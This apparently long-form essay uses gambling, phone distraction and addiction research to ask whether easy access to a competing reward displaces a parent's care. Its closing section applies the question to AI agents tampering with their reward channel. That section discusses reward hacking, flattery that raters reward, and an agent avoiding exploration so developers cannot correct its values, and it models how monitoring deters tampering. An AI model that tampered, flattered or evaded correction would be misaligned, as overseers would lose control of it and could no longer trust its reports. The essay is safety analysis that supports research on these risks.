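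The contrast between mobile and in-person betting is good evidence that access matters. A bet on a football game offers much the same winnings at a counter as on a phone, but a parent can place the phone bet while in the room with the child. Mobile betting also attracts far more customers, though, so the contrast cannot show whether each mobile bettor is more likely to mistreat a child or whether there are just more mobile bettors.

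Reports clustered at weekends and around major sporting events. Stop Predatory Gambling takes this as a sign that stress and losses are responsible, which is reasonable, but the timing alone does not establish it. Inattention could produce the same pattern. A father who has bet $200 on a game may ignore a toddler for three hours while he watches it, and any resulting accident would happen that afternoon. Children are also at home with their parents more at weekends.

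The result of the game could help separate these explanations. If parents neglect children because they are absorbed in a bet, the harm should occur during the game, whoever wins. If losing money makes parents angry or desperate, the harm should be greater after lost bets, and more of it should be violent.

### Violence after an unexpected defeat

*Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence* (Arnesen and Matsuzawa, 2025) uses game results in this way to study violence between partners. The researchers combined NFL results with records from 2,447 police agencies in 40 states. They assigned each county the team with the nearest stadium and counted reports of men assaulting or threatening a partner at home between noon and midnight on Sundays.

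The study focused mainly on upset losses, in which the home team lost although bookmakers had favoured it by at least four points. The odds already reflect what people know about the teams, so whether a particular favourite loses is close to random. Families in places with an upset loss should therefore be much like families in places where the favourite won.

On simple averages, the rate of partner violence was 19 per cent higher after an upset loss than after an expected win in states with legal betting, compared with 3.6 per cent higher in states without it. After controlling for the weather, holidays and lasting differences between places, Arnesen and Matsuzawa estimate the increase at 8.5 to 9.6 per cent when betting is legal.

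Their estimate of how much betting adds to the effect of an upset loss is less settled. It is 10 percentage points in the abstract, 6 to 7 in the introduction, and 4.1 to 6.3 in the results. The estimates probably differ because the highest is only the extra response to an upset loss, while the lowest ones are that response minus a general fall in violence in states with legal betting.

The results suggest that losing money plays an important part in the violence. The effect appeared in states with mobile betting but not where people could bet only in person. It was large on Sundays just after payday and small on other Sundays. It was also greater in states where people bet more, and it was gone by Monday morning. Long-term money worries would not disappear overnight, so the violence looks more like an immediate reaction to the loss.

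Other explanations are possible. People who bet in person may be in a bar or casino during the game, away from their partners. Betting may also make fans care more about their team, which Arnesen and Matsuzawa did not test. Rice University's *Legal sports betting linked to sharp increases in violent crime, study finds* describes research by Wenche Wang and Hua Gong, who found more assaults and thefts during and just after games in states with legal betting. Crime rose most when the result was a surprise, but they suspect that both the lost money and the stress of a close game contribute.

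Walker and Evans accuse Arnesen and Matsuzawa of drawing a sweeping conclusion from one narrow kind of game. The criticism is fair about the amount of violence, because the average team has only about one upset loss a season. The suggestion that Arnesen and Matsuzawa picked upset losses to get a politically useful result is less convincing, because they took the approach from a study that David Card and Gordon Dahl published in 2011, seven years before the Supreme Court's decision.

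None of this evidence measures how parents treat their children, but it supports the view that mobile betting harms families mostly through losses and anger. The little evidence on time spent on betting apps supports it too. In *Mobile Gambling*, Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues tracked the phones of 317 parents of young children for a week. Fifteen parents used gambling apps, for an average of 9.4 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 53 minutes. Nine minutes is too little to displace much care, although it does not include the hours a parent may spend watching the game.

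The sample probably misses many of the parents who bet most, because only 25 of the 317 parents were fathers. Four of those fathers used gambling apps, compared with 11 of the 292 mothers. Parents who used the apps had lower incomes for their household size, but their average score for symptoms of depression was almost the same as that of other parents (8.5 and 8.8). Depression does not seem to explain who gambled, although 15 app users are too few to rule it out.

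### Children left outside casinos

Cases like the one in Florida show displacement most clearly, and Pennsylvania's counts show how the number of such cases has changed. *PA Gaming Control Board Launches Awareness Campaign Focused on Adults Leaving Children* (Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board, 2022) gives a figure for the year before as well as the total of 269 incidents for most of 2022. *PA Gaming Control Board Bans Four Adults from Gambling at Casinos* (Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board, 2023) compares the first seven months of 2022 and 2023. Subtracting its 2022 total from the 269 gives a figure for the late summer and autumn of 2022.

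| Period | Incidents | Incidents per month |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2021 | 171 | 14 |
| January to July 2022 | 197 | 28 |
| August to mid-November 2022 | 72 | 21 |
| January to July 2023 | 126 | 18 |

The board's executive director, Kevin O'Toole, linked the growing number of incidents to new casinos and new kinds of games. The access explanation predicts this growth, but the count also depends on how many people visit casinos and how carefully guards check the car parks. The pandemic may have kept visitors away in 2021, and the announcements don't include the number of parents who gambled each year, which is needed to calculate a rate of incidents.

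According to *Kids left alone at casinos while parents gamble is a problem* (Long, 2022), the board recorded 147 incidents involving 268 children at a single casino, Wind Creek in Bethlehem, between January 2021 and April 2022. Pennsylvania had 16 casinos at the time, but Wind Creek would have accounted for about 40 per cent of the state's total even if every incident in the first seven months of 2022 had happened by the end of April. Wind Creek may have attracted more families, or its guards may have been better at finding the children.

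Incidents fell by 36 per cent, from 197 to 126, without any casino moving further away. In November 2022 the board launched "Don't Gamble with Kids", a campaign with television and radio announcements. It warned parents that they could face a lifetime ban from the casino, placement on the state's exclusion list, criminal charges and a child welfare investigation. Wind Creek had already announced its own safety plan in May. These measures raised the expected penalty for leaving a child without making the slot machine harder to reach, and they may also have reminded some parents of the danger.

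It is hard to credit the campaign with most of the fall in incidents, because they had already dropped from 28 a month to 21 before it began. They fell to 18 afterwards. The earlier drop could be due to Wind Creek's plan, the end of the school holidays or chance. The rate in 2023 was still higher than in 2021.

The incidents also vary in seriousness. In the 2023 announcement, a woman left a 13-year-old in a car for 39 minutes, and a man left a six-year-old for 1 hour and 44 minutes. In a case from October 2025, the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board reported that a woman had left children aged 2, 6 and 12 for 29 minutes. She may have been relying on the oldest to look after the others. Of the 441 minors in the 2022 figures, 68 were six or younger. Many parents would leave a 13-year-old alone for 39 minutes while they went shopping, so the total is an unreliable count of parents who put gambling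 before a child's safety. In June 2026 the board banned four more adults for leaving minors unattended, according to its *PA Gaming Control Board Revokes Gambling Privileges from 18 Persons* (2026).

Online gambling could even reduce these incidents. Pennsylvania allows casino games on phones, so a parent can play slots without leaving a child in a car park. If some parents have made that switch, easier access has reduced the number of children left in hot cars but exposed more families to losses at home. The casino records cannot show whether this has happened, because they don't include parents who gamble at home.

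### Phones and brief lapses of attention

The parents whom Radesky and colleagues tracked used their phones for an average of 5.7 hours a day, and most did not use them to gamble. A phone offers messages, news and videos within seconds and at almost no cost, so it is the most accessible competing reward most parents have. If access alone decided whether parents kept caring for their children, neglect should now be almost as common as smartphones.

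In 2017 the economist Craig Palsson studied how children's injuries changed as smartphones spread. In its early years in the United States, the iPhone worked only on AT&T's network, whose faster 3G service reached some places before others. Palsson found that after 3G arrived, emergency visits rose by about 5 per cent for children aged 5 or under but did not rise for those aged 6 to 10.

The difference between the age groups suggests that distracted parents were the cause, since younger children need closer watching. If families had become quicker to go to hospital because they could look up symptoms on a phone, visits by older children should have risen too. The increase was also greatest in activities where supervision matters. But Palsson did not observe any parents, so the evidence of distraction is indirect.

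A parent whose toddler gets hurt while they are looking at a phone can still care about the child. Suppose a ten-second glance at the phone carries a one-in-a-million chance of an injury. A parent who glances 100 times a day does so 36,500 times a year, which brings the yearly risk to about 3.6 per cent. Each glance may seem reasonable even to a parent who would give up the phone forever to prevent the injury. As with the addicts in Heyman's account, the harm is apparent only when the choices are added together.

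In 2017, Jessa Reed and colleagues asked 38 mothers to teach their two-year-olds two new words, one at a time, and interrupted one of the lessons with a short phone call. The children learned the word from the uninterrupted lesson but not the other, although they heard both words equally often. The experiment shows that an interruption can keep a child from learning a word. It doesn't show how strongly a phone tempts a parent, because the mothers were required to take the call.

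Phones may also affect how parents feel. In 2019 Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn reported an experiment in which they randomly assigned parents visiting a science museum to use their phones either a lot or very little. Heavy use made parents feel more distracted, and more distracted parents felt less connected to their children. This raises the possibility that years of distraction make time with a child less rewarding, though an effect during one visit doesn't show a lasting loss of care.

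Studies of everyday phone use find smaller and less consistent effects. Marcelo Toledo-Vargas and colleagues combined 21 studies in 2025 and found that young children whose parents used technology around them had slightly weaker attachment and slightly more behavioural problems. These are correlations. A tired or lonely parent may use a phone more and respond less, and a child's difficult behaviour may lead a parent to use the phone more.

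Kathryn Modecki and colleagues (2020) found almost no general link between phone use and parenting. They surveyed 3,659 parents and analysed the answers in 84 ways to check that the result did not depend on one choice of method. When phones took little time away from the family, parents who used them more reported slightly better parenting. A parent might use a phone to arrange a doctor's appointment or get advice from a friend. The parents were describing their own behaviour, though, and may not have noticed when they failed to respond to their children.

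Care can also resume more easily when the distraction is a phone than when it is a casino. A parent reading messages beside a playground can hear a child scream and be there in seconds, so the child's distress competes directly with the phone. A parent at a slot machine can't hear a child in the car park, so a preference for the game that might otherwise be brief can last for an hour and 44 minutes.

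## Why most people with easy access go on caring

American adults can buy alcohol in most supermarkets, and in many states they can buy marijuana legally too. As with phones, easy access does not lead most parents to neglect their children. National figures suggest that even most parents who have become dependent on alcohol or drugs do not neglect them.

### How many people develop a disorder

In 2025, 44.6 million people aged 12 or older in the United States, or 15.3 per cent, had a substance use disorder, according to a yearly government survey (Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, 2026). Their repeated use of alcohol or drugs had harmed their health or kept them from meeting their responsibilities at work, school or home. Addiction Policy Forum reports that 54.1 per cent of these disorders were mild and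 22.5 per cent severe, so about 10 million people, or 3.5 per cent of that age group, had a severe disorder. The survey leaves out prisoners and homeless people who are not in shelters, so the true figure is probably higher.

The table compares the number of users with the number of people who had a disorder, using figures from the same release and from SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026). Alcohol use covers the past month, and all other figures cover the past year.

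| Substance | Users (millions) | People with a disorder (millions) | Disorders per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 129.1 | 25.7 | 20 |
| Marijuana | 61.6 | 19.3 | 31 |
| Stimulants, misused | 9.5 | 4.5 | 47 |
| Opioids, misused | 7.1 | 4.0 | 56 |

The last column is approximate. More people drink in a year than in a month, so the true figure for alcohol is below 20. The figures for stimulants and opioids are also too high, because some people develop a disorder while taking a drug as prescribed and so don't count as misusing it.

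Alcohol is the easiest of these substances to get. It has the lowest rate of disorder among its users but the largest number of people with a disorder. Access seems to strongly affect how many people take a substance, but whether they develop a disorder depends more on the drug and on who takes it. People who go to a dealer for heroin are already unusual, which may partly explain why so many opioid users are dependent.

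### From a disorder to a child's removal

NIH's *Millions of U.S. kids live with parents with substance use disorders* (2025) reports an estimate that almost 19 million American children, a quarter of the total, lived with a parent with a substance use disorder in 2023. For more than 7.5 million of them, the parent's disorder was moderate or severe. The disorder involved alcohol for more than 12 million, and illegal drugs other than cannabis for about 1 million.

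Far fewer children enter care outside the home. In the 2025 fiscal year, 60,732 did so with parental alcohol or drug abuse among the recorded circumstances, according to NCSACW's *Number of Children who Entered Out of Home Care* (2026). That is about 3 for every 1,000 children with an affected parent. If all of them were among the 7.5 million children with a moderately or severely affected parent, the rate for that group would be about 8 per 1,000.

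At a constant yearly rate of 3.2 per 1,000, about 6 per cent of children who always lived with an affected parent would enter care at some point in their 18 years of childhood. At 8.1 per 1,000, about 14 per cent would. The risk is not constant, since 28 per cent of the children who entered care were under one year old, and some children enter more than once.

Counts of removals also miss most neglect. Agencies use foster care as a last resort, according to *Prevalence and Treatment of Maternal Substance Use Disorder in Child Welfare*. At the earlier figure of one removal for every three confirmed cases, these families would have about 180,000 confirmed cases a year, or roughly 1 child in 100. Caseworkers in different states also probably record the reasons for removal differently. Child Trends found that the share of foster care entries attributed to parental drug use in 2023 ranged from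 under 1 per cent to 60 per cent, depending on the state, and parents are unlikely to differ that much between states.

Even if the true rate of serious neglect were several times higher than 1 in 100, most children with an affected parent would not experience it in any given year. Their parents have easy access to the reward and want it badly enough to have a disorder. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that easy access determines whether people go on caring.

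### Soldiers who left heroin in Vietnam

American soldiers had unusually easy access to heroin in Vietnam, and much less once they went home. In 1971 President Nixon's drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what became of them. *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes how her team drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates. The team interviewed 95 per cent of the men 8 to 12 months later and collected urine from 92 per cent.

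In the random sample, 34 per cent had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 per cent had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After returning, 10 per cent used heroin at least once, but just under 1 per cent became addicted again, or roughly one in twenty of those who had been dependent. Three years after their return, 2 per cent were addicted.

Heroin was effectively much more expensive for veterans in the United States than it had been in Vietnam. This weakens one objection to the access explanation, which is that most veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived. In Vietnam, heroin was about 90 per cent pure and a day's supply cost $6, so soldiers could smoke it. In the United States, a single bag cost $20 and was less than 10 per cent pure, so injection was the only efficient way to use it. The veterans also said they feared addiction,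 illness and arrest, and that friends and family would strongly disapprove.

The change of setting might instead explain why the men stopped using heroin, since they had left behind a war, boredom and homesickness. But they continued to use cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at much the same rates as in Vietnam. If leaving the war had been enough to end their heroin use, it should have reduced their use of these drugs too. Hall and Weier draw a similar conclusion about price, availability and disapproval.

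Drinking changed in the opposite direction to heroin use. About one in four of the men had drunk heavily before Vietnam, and one in six drank heavily in Vietnam, where the army allowed enlisted men only beer. Three years after their return, more than a third had serious problems with alcohol, especially those who had used heroin. Some veterans' children may therefore have had a father who drank instead of one who used heroin.

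The soldiers most likely to become addicted in Vietnam were those who had already used opiates, often codeine cough syrup. Opiate use was most common among men who came from large cities, had less education and had relatives with a history of drug use or crime. The few who became addicted again at home and sought treatment relapsed about as often as other treated addicts.

Easy access probably explains most of the difference between the 20 per cent rate of heroin dependence in Vietnam and the 1 per cent rate at home, and the war probably explains some of the rest. But easy access does not explain why two-thirds of the men never took heroin when it was cheap, pure and easy to get.

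### Anaesthetists and their drugs

Anaesthetists handle strong opioids almost every working day. *Substance Use Disorder in Physicians* followed 44,736 American doctors after their training in anaesthesiology and found evidence of a disorder in 601, or 0.75 cases per 1,000 doctors a year. Over a 30-year career, that rate would add up to about 2.2 per cent. This figure can't be compared with the 15.3 per cent in the national survey, because the researchers counted only cases that led to a report to a certifying body or to death, missing doctors who, for example, drank too much and told no one.

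Other doctors are a fairer comparison, since they have also passed years of exams and could lose their licences. *Anesthesiologists with substance use disorders* (2009) reports a higher rate of these disorders among anaesthetists than among other physicians. Access to opioids is a plausible reason, although some people may choose the specialty because they are already interested in the drugs.

Access also seems to affect which drugs anaesthesia staff misuse. OpenAnesthesia's *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesia Providers* reports that they misuse opioids most often, and that misuse of propofol is common and growing. Propofol is an injected anaesthetic that few people outside a hospital can get.

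Anaesthetists in training had an even higher rate, 2.87 cases per 1,000 a year as of 2009. That is nearly four times the rate among those who had finished training. Both groups work with the same drugs, so access alone can't explain the difference. The most vulnerable doctors may develop a disorder early and then leave the profession or die, leaving a more resistant group. Supervisors may also notice a trainee's problem sooner, and the two rates cover different years.

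### What protects people

The simplest protection is never to try the reward. SAMHSA estimates that 581,000 Americans used heroin in 2025, only about 5,000 of them for the first time. If Redish is right about how drugs gain value, heroin competes much less strongly with care for a parent who has never used it. But whether people try heroin depends partly on how easy it is to get. A third of the soldiers tried it when it cost $6 a day.

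Having something better to do also helps. Rats choose company over methamphetamine when each takes one press, and people may do the same for work, friends or a cause. *What does a dollar mean to you?* (Shirazi, Carley and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people with the strongest sense of purpose in life were less likely to misuse drugs later. It also cites one in which cocaine-dependent patients who had a stronger sense of purpose before a 30-day residential programme responded better to it. The researchers measured purpose before they knew the outcome, so they could not have inferred it from who relapsed. This is some of the better evidence that a person's values affect what they do with a drug in reach, although purpose is not the same as love for a child.

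Foresight and penalties work together, because a distant punishment deters only people who think about it. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that in 1943, 13 per cent of voluntary patients at the federal drug hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, were abstinent six months after leaving, compared with 27 per cent of patients on probation and 31 per cent of those on parole. The patients under supervision could expect punishment if they relapsed, though most of them still did. They may also have differed from the voluntary patients in other ways.

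#### Pregnancy and motherhood

Attachment to a child is the most important protection here. Pereira and Morrell introduce their rat experiments by citing evidence in people that the motivation to care for a child can reduce new mothers' drug use and help them abstain. They add that treatment is generally more effective when it supports the relationship between mother and infant, and that many mothers in such programmes stop using drugs for the first time.

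It is hard to tell how much of this is due to love. A pregnant woman who uses drugs may also fear harming her own health or losing the baby to foster care. Mothers who keep their babies during treatment may have been less ill to begin with. Still, at least one of the West Virginia mothers seems to have stayed off drugs for the baby's sake.

Keeping mother and baby together also brings the rewards of care closer. In the earlier example, the mother chose the drug because it was worth 40 to her, while care, with its rewards 10 hours away, was worth only 33.3. If the baby is in the room and the wait is only two hours, care is worth 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 2), or 71.4. She now chooses care, even though she loves the baby no more than before and the drug is just as close. Removing a baby may be necessary for its safety, but in this model it also takes away one of the mother's best reasons to stop using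 the drug.

### Paying people to abstain

Contingency management rewards abstinence immediately. Patients who test negative for a drug receive a voucher or a chance to win a prize, while the drug remains as easy to get as before. In the worked example, the drug is worth 6.7 units more than care, so any immediate payment worth more than that would change the choice.

In 1991 Stephen Higgins's group offered people addicted to cocaine cash incentives for abstinence, along with education about the drug. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* reports that these participants stayed abstinent significantly longer than people in a 12-step programme, though the education may have contributed. Shirazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in people with stimulant disorders, in which contingency management, a treatment based on such incentives, kept more patients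 in treatment than cognitive behavioural therapy and led to less stimulant use during the trial. They also report that larger and more immediate rewards work better, as delay discounting predicts.

These results suggest that addicts can turn down a drug that is within reach. But the results don't show that values alone are enough, since the patients needed an extra reward to abstain even though many of them already wanted to.

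The benefit also tends to fade after the payments stop. The model predicts this too, unless the months of abstinence have raised the value of care or lowered the drug's value. Shirazi and colleagues cite one study in which motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that draws out a patient's own reasons for change, had greater long-term benefits. Their proposal, which is still a hypothesis, is to combine the two, for example by letting a grandmother earn tickets to take her grandchildren to the zoo.

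Community reinforcement is meant to make life without the drug more rewarding by changing the patient's surroundings. Unlike a voucher, a job or a repaired marriage can go on rewarding a parent after the programme ends. Shirazi and colleagues describe the evidence for this approach as growing.

### Closing off the reward in advance

Self-exclusion is a form of self-binding in which a gambler asks a casino or regulator to bar them. A gambler whose preferences reverse, as the parent's did in the earlier example, would sign the form at noon and regret it at eight in the evening, when the ban must hold. The ban works if the trouble of getting round it, such as the risk of being caught at the door, outweighs the 6.7 units by which gambling beats care.

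A gambling ban has to cover betting apps as well as casinos, or the gambler may switch to the apps. It also has to be hard to cancel, because the gambler may soon demand to be let back in, just as Portenoy's patient demanded her stimulator back.

People can commit themselves to avoiding a drug by taking a medicine that changes its effects. Naltrexone occupies the brain's opioid receptors, so a dose of heroin has little effect. Someone who takes it as a daily pill has to choose again every morning, while a monthly injection removes that choice for weeks. Disulfiram leaves alcohol just as easy to buy but makes people who take it ill if they drink.

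Few people use such medicines. According to SAMHSA, 1.1 million people took medication for an alcohol use disorder in 2025, about 4 per cent of those who had one. Only 15.7 per cent of adults who needed treatment for alcohol or drugs received any. Yet 73 per cent of adults who thought they had ever had a problem with alcohol or drugs considered themselves recovered or in recovery. The survey defined neither "problem" nor "recovery", so some of these people may still have been drinking heavily. Even so, formal treatment cannot be the main reason most people with easy access go on caring for their children.

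### Who is most at risk

Mental illness is one of the clearest marks of vulnerability. In 2025, 54.6 million American adults had a mental illness other than a substance use disorder, and 18.5 million of them (34 per cent) also had a substance use disorder. Among the other 210 million adults, the rate was at most 12 per cent. The survey can't show which problem came first, and drug use can both cause depression and result from it.

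Depression is also linked to continued use after someone has become dependent. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed Australian heroin users for 18 to 20 years, and the share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7 to 24.4 per cent over that time. The odds of recent use were almost twice as high among people with major depression. Income from a wage and years of schooling made no clear difference. Nearly all of them were already using heroin when the study began, so it cannot show whether poverty makes people more likely to start.

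Poverty makes a lapse more harmful, and it can also make the alternatives to a drug less attractive. Trauma was common among the Flemish mothers in treatment, but a study of patients alone can't show how many traumatised parents never develop a disorder. Genes also contribute to addiction, according to Shirazi and colleagues. But someone with a high genetic risk of opioid addiction still has to encounter an opioid, so whether those genes cause harm could depend on where the person lives.

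### A small risk per parent and a large effect of access

Access and the strength of care can jointly explain neglect if each changes how much the other matters. Suppose 1,000 parents live near a new casino. Twenty would neglect their children to gamble even if the nearest casino were five hours away, 80 would do so only if it were close, and 900 would not do so in either case. The casino raises the number who neglect their children fivefold, from 20 to 100. But 90 per cent of the parents still do not neglect their children, and anyone who predicted that a particular parent would lapse because of the casino would usually be wrong.

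Values determine how many parents are in the group of 80. If better treatment for depression and closer contact with their children moved half of them into the group of 900, the same casino would cause 40 extra lapses instead of 80. If hardship instead moved 100 parents from the group of 900 into the group of 80, the casino would cause 180. So access decides the outcome for some parents, but the number of such parents depends on the people and their circumstances.

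The Vietnam figures follow the same pattern. Dependence was about 20 times as common among soldiers in Vietnam as after they came home, yet four out of five soldiers never became dependent there.

Small risks matter when they apply to a whole country. The United States has about 75 million children, so if a change in access led to one more child in every 1,000 being removed from home each year, there would be 75,000 more removals. That would more than double the number now linked to parental alcohol or drug abuse, though 998 of every 1,000 children would still be at home.

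## Whether the human cases carry over to AI agents

Most parents who live near a casino still look after their children, and a developer might hope that most well-trained AI agents would likewise leave their reward channel alone. The argument for securing the channel anyway draws on the parents who lapse. It has six steps:

1. Reward helps to form a person's care for others, and the care can then last without it.
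2. An accessible competing reward can still displace that care.
3. Reward also helps to form whatever values an AI agent acquires in training.
4. An agent that can reach its reward channel has a competing reward that is cheaper, faster and more certain than any drug.
5. Such an agent will come to pursue that reward instead of its task, however good its values were.
6. Developers should therefore secure or remove the channel, and should not rely on the agent's values.

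The evidence from animals and families supports the first two steps, but it shows displacement only in some individuals. Step 5 covers every agent, so it needs other support. Most of the dispute is about whether an agent would choose a high score (step 4) and whether it would pursue one if it had access (step 5).

### Whether an agent wants its reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* disputes step 4. Policy-gradient training adjusts an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. This works even if the agent knows nothing about the reward. Turner gives the example of a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because someone presses a reward button whenever it does so. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, which was probably about rubbish. If the robot later finds out what the button does and can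 reach it, it still has no particular reason to press it, because its training never strengthened plans to press buttons. The button therefore would not be a competing reward.

The robot may even have a reason to avoid the button. Pressing it would reinforce that behavior, so the robot would then put away less rubbish, which is a bad outcome by its present values.

Tomasik (2014) makes a similar point about a parent of two who gives their own happiness a weight of 1 and each child's a weight of 0.5. Suppose the parent could enter a machine that would make them believe the whole family was perfectly happy. At home, the parent's happiness is 5 and each child's is 6, so the weighted total is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. In the machine, the parent's happiness would be 10, but the children would have lost a parent. If their happiness fell to 0, the total would be 10. Once inside, though, the parent would believe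 that everyone's happiness was 10 and would put the total at 20. The parent would therefore accept the machine if they judged it by what they would believe inside, but not if they judged it by what they believe before entering.

Tomasik expects AIs with a detailed model of the world to consider wireheading in advance and usually refuse it, but is unsure and has heard of AIs that did wirehead. Simpler learners might do it by accident, like a light-seeking robot that gets stuck against a bulb. Turner worries about agents that don't yet understand the button, and recommends keeping it away from them until they can predict what pressing it would do, much as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. So even someone who rejects step 4 might want to restrict access to the button early in training.

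*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) raises another objection to step 4. It treats a reward signal as evidence of what is valuable, much as light on the retina is evidence of how far away something is. A rational agent that produced the signal artificially would know that the signal was misleading and could disregard it, as people disregard an optical illusion once they understand it.

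Knowing that the feeling comes from the drug may explain why many people have no wish to try heroin, but heroin users know this too, and many keep using it. An AI agent in training has even less chance to disregard a false signal, because the training algorithm changes its weights whether or not the agent believes the score. De Font-Reaulx accepts that learning can fail when the signal is systematically misleading, for example if sweetness is the signal for healthy food.

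### How training can favour tampering anyway

Some critics of Turner agree that agents learn to care about things in the world, but point out that the stored score is also in the world, as a number in a computer's memory. A policy that aims to make that number as large as possible will earn a lot of reward, so training will strengthen it if it ever appears. Step 5 could then be right even if the agent did not want reward at first.

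On this view, whether an agent ends up wireheading depends on how powerful the training algorithm is, how easy it is to tamper, and which policies the network learns most readily. People usually avoid wireheading by keeping temptations out of reach, which works because the brain's reward system is a crude learner. Addiction happens when someone fails to foresee what the first doses will do. An agent might find it harder to avoid wireheading this way if its training algorithm is more powerful.

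The weak point in this reply is its assumption that the policy will appear. Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest reward, but only if they try everything. Turner notes that a person who learned in this way would eventually cross the world to take cocaine. Real agents try only a small part of what they could do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that many current models finish training without some kinds of reward hacking that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. An agent that is caught and penalised for reward hacking a few times early in training might also never try a subtler hack that would have worked.

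An agent could deliberately avoid trying something. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and compares it to never smoking a cigarette for fear of becoming addicted. The essay warns that an agent with bad values could use the same method to stop developers from correcting those values.

Critics reply that this kind of foresight works only if the agent can recognise situations in which it could earn more reward without doing the task better. A cigarette is easy to recognise, and so is a file that contains the agent's score. But suppose human raters slightly prefer flattering answers to accurate ones. Flattery then earns a little extra reward in every ordinary conversation, and the agent can't avoid those. Good values and foresight should therefore protect better against reward tampering, which requires a distinct act, than against milder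 forms of reward hacking.

#### Agents that plan

Turner's essay is about agents whose training strengthens actions that have already been rewarded. Other agents plan by comparing possible futures and choosing the one with the highest score. If that score is the reward itself, the agent pursues reward, and it can predict that tampering would increase its reward without ever having tampered. Game-playing programs that search ahead have shown this kind of single-mindedness. When they were winning, they would give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because their reward depended on winning and not on the margin.

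In practice, such programs rely heavily on a learned estimate of how good each position is. An agent that plans this way might consider tampering and reject it because its learned values rate the result as bad. Whether planning makes step 4 true therefore depends on whether the agent judges possible outcomes by the reward itself or by values it learned earlier.

Ordinary training can also produce an agent that adapts to changes in reward without further training. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull the rewarded lever, and will keep pulling it if training stops and the experimenter then moves the reward to the other lever. A network that can remember its recent rewards, and whose training included many such changes, will switch levers after a few failures even though its weights stay fixed. Turner's account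 fits the network without memory better, but language-model agents that read test results as they work are more like the network with memory.

### How fast a rare act of tampering spreads

A small model shows what good values and restricted access each contribute. An agent either does its task or tampers with its reward, and tampering earns 1 more than the task. The agent tampers with probability p = σ(x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and x is a number that training adjusts. If the task earns r, the expected reward is r + p. The policy gradient at a learning rate of 1 changes x at the rate at which expected reward rises with x:

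dx/dt = p(1 − p)

Since p itself changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of x, the rate of change of p is:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × dx/dt = [p(1 − p)]²

When p is small, this is roughly p². One factor of p is there because training can reward tampering only when it happens. The other is there because p hardly responds to x when it is close to zero. If p starts at p₀, the time it takes to reach 0.5 is:

T = (1 − p₀)/p₀ − p₀/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀]

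This comes to about 108 time units from p₀ = 0.01 and about 1,013 from p₀ = 0.001. If p₀ is exactly 0, tampering never begins.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same squared term in a slightly larger model and describes long plateaus on which learning almost stops. On such a plateau, p takes about 905 of the 1,013 units to rise from 0.001 to 0.01. A developer who checked the agent after 900 units would find it tampering in fewer than one attempt in 100 and might conclude that its values were not changing.

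In this model, the agent's values set the starting probability of tampering, and access sets the gain from it. If the gain is g instead of 1, the whole rate is multiplied by g. With p₀ = 0.01, cutting the gain to 0.1 raises the time to about 1,082 units, which is about the same delay as from values that make tampering ten times rarer. A gain of zero removes the pressure to tamper, whatever the agent's values.

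The gain from tampering also depends on the risk of being caught, so monitoring an agent is like raising a drug's effective price. Suppose monitors catch a quarter of tampering attempts, and an attempt earns 1 more than the task if it goes uncaught and 3 less if it is caught. The average gain is then 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. If monitors catch more than a quarter, the average gain is negative and training makes tampering rarer.

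Removing the extra reward for tampering may even help good values. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that when several behaviours tie for the highest reward and others earn less, the tied behaviours that start out more common become even more common relative to the rarer ones. If tampering and honest work earned the same and careless work earned less, an agent that started out mostly honest would do even more honest work relative to tampering.

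#### How long values can hold out

An agent with good values may still tamper eventually if the gain remains. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that training of this type eventually settles on the action with the highest reward, though it can be very slow when that action is rare. The formula for p also never gives exactly zero. But training is finite. If an agent would tamper once in a billion attempts and training includes a million, the chance that it ever tampers during training is about one in 1,000. Values that strong would be almost as good as removing access, though a developer would struggle to confirm such a low rate by testing.

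The delay also depends on the training method. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, compares the rewards for several attempts at the same problem and divides the differences by the spread of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that this gives a successful attempt a weight of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of success. The weight is about 32 when one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If success means tampering, GRPO strongly reinforces the rare attempts that tamper.

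Another possible rule is replicator dynamics, from evolutionary theory, in which a behaviour grows in proportion to how common it is and how far its reward exceeds the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) proposes a training method based on this rule because the ordinary policy gradient is slow to revive a rare action. The table applies all three rules to the example.

| Training rule | Rate of change of p | Time to 0.5 from 0.01 | Time to 0.5 from 0.001 |
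|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | [p(1 − p)]² | 108 | 1,013 |
| GRPO scaling | [p(1 − p)]^1.5 | 20 | 63 |
| Replicator dynamics | p(1 − p) | 4.6 | 6.9 |

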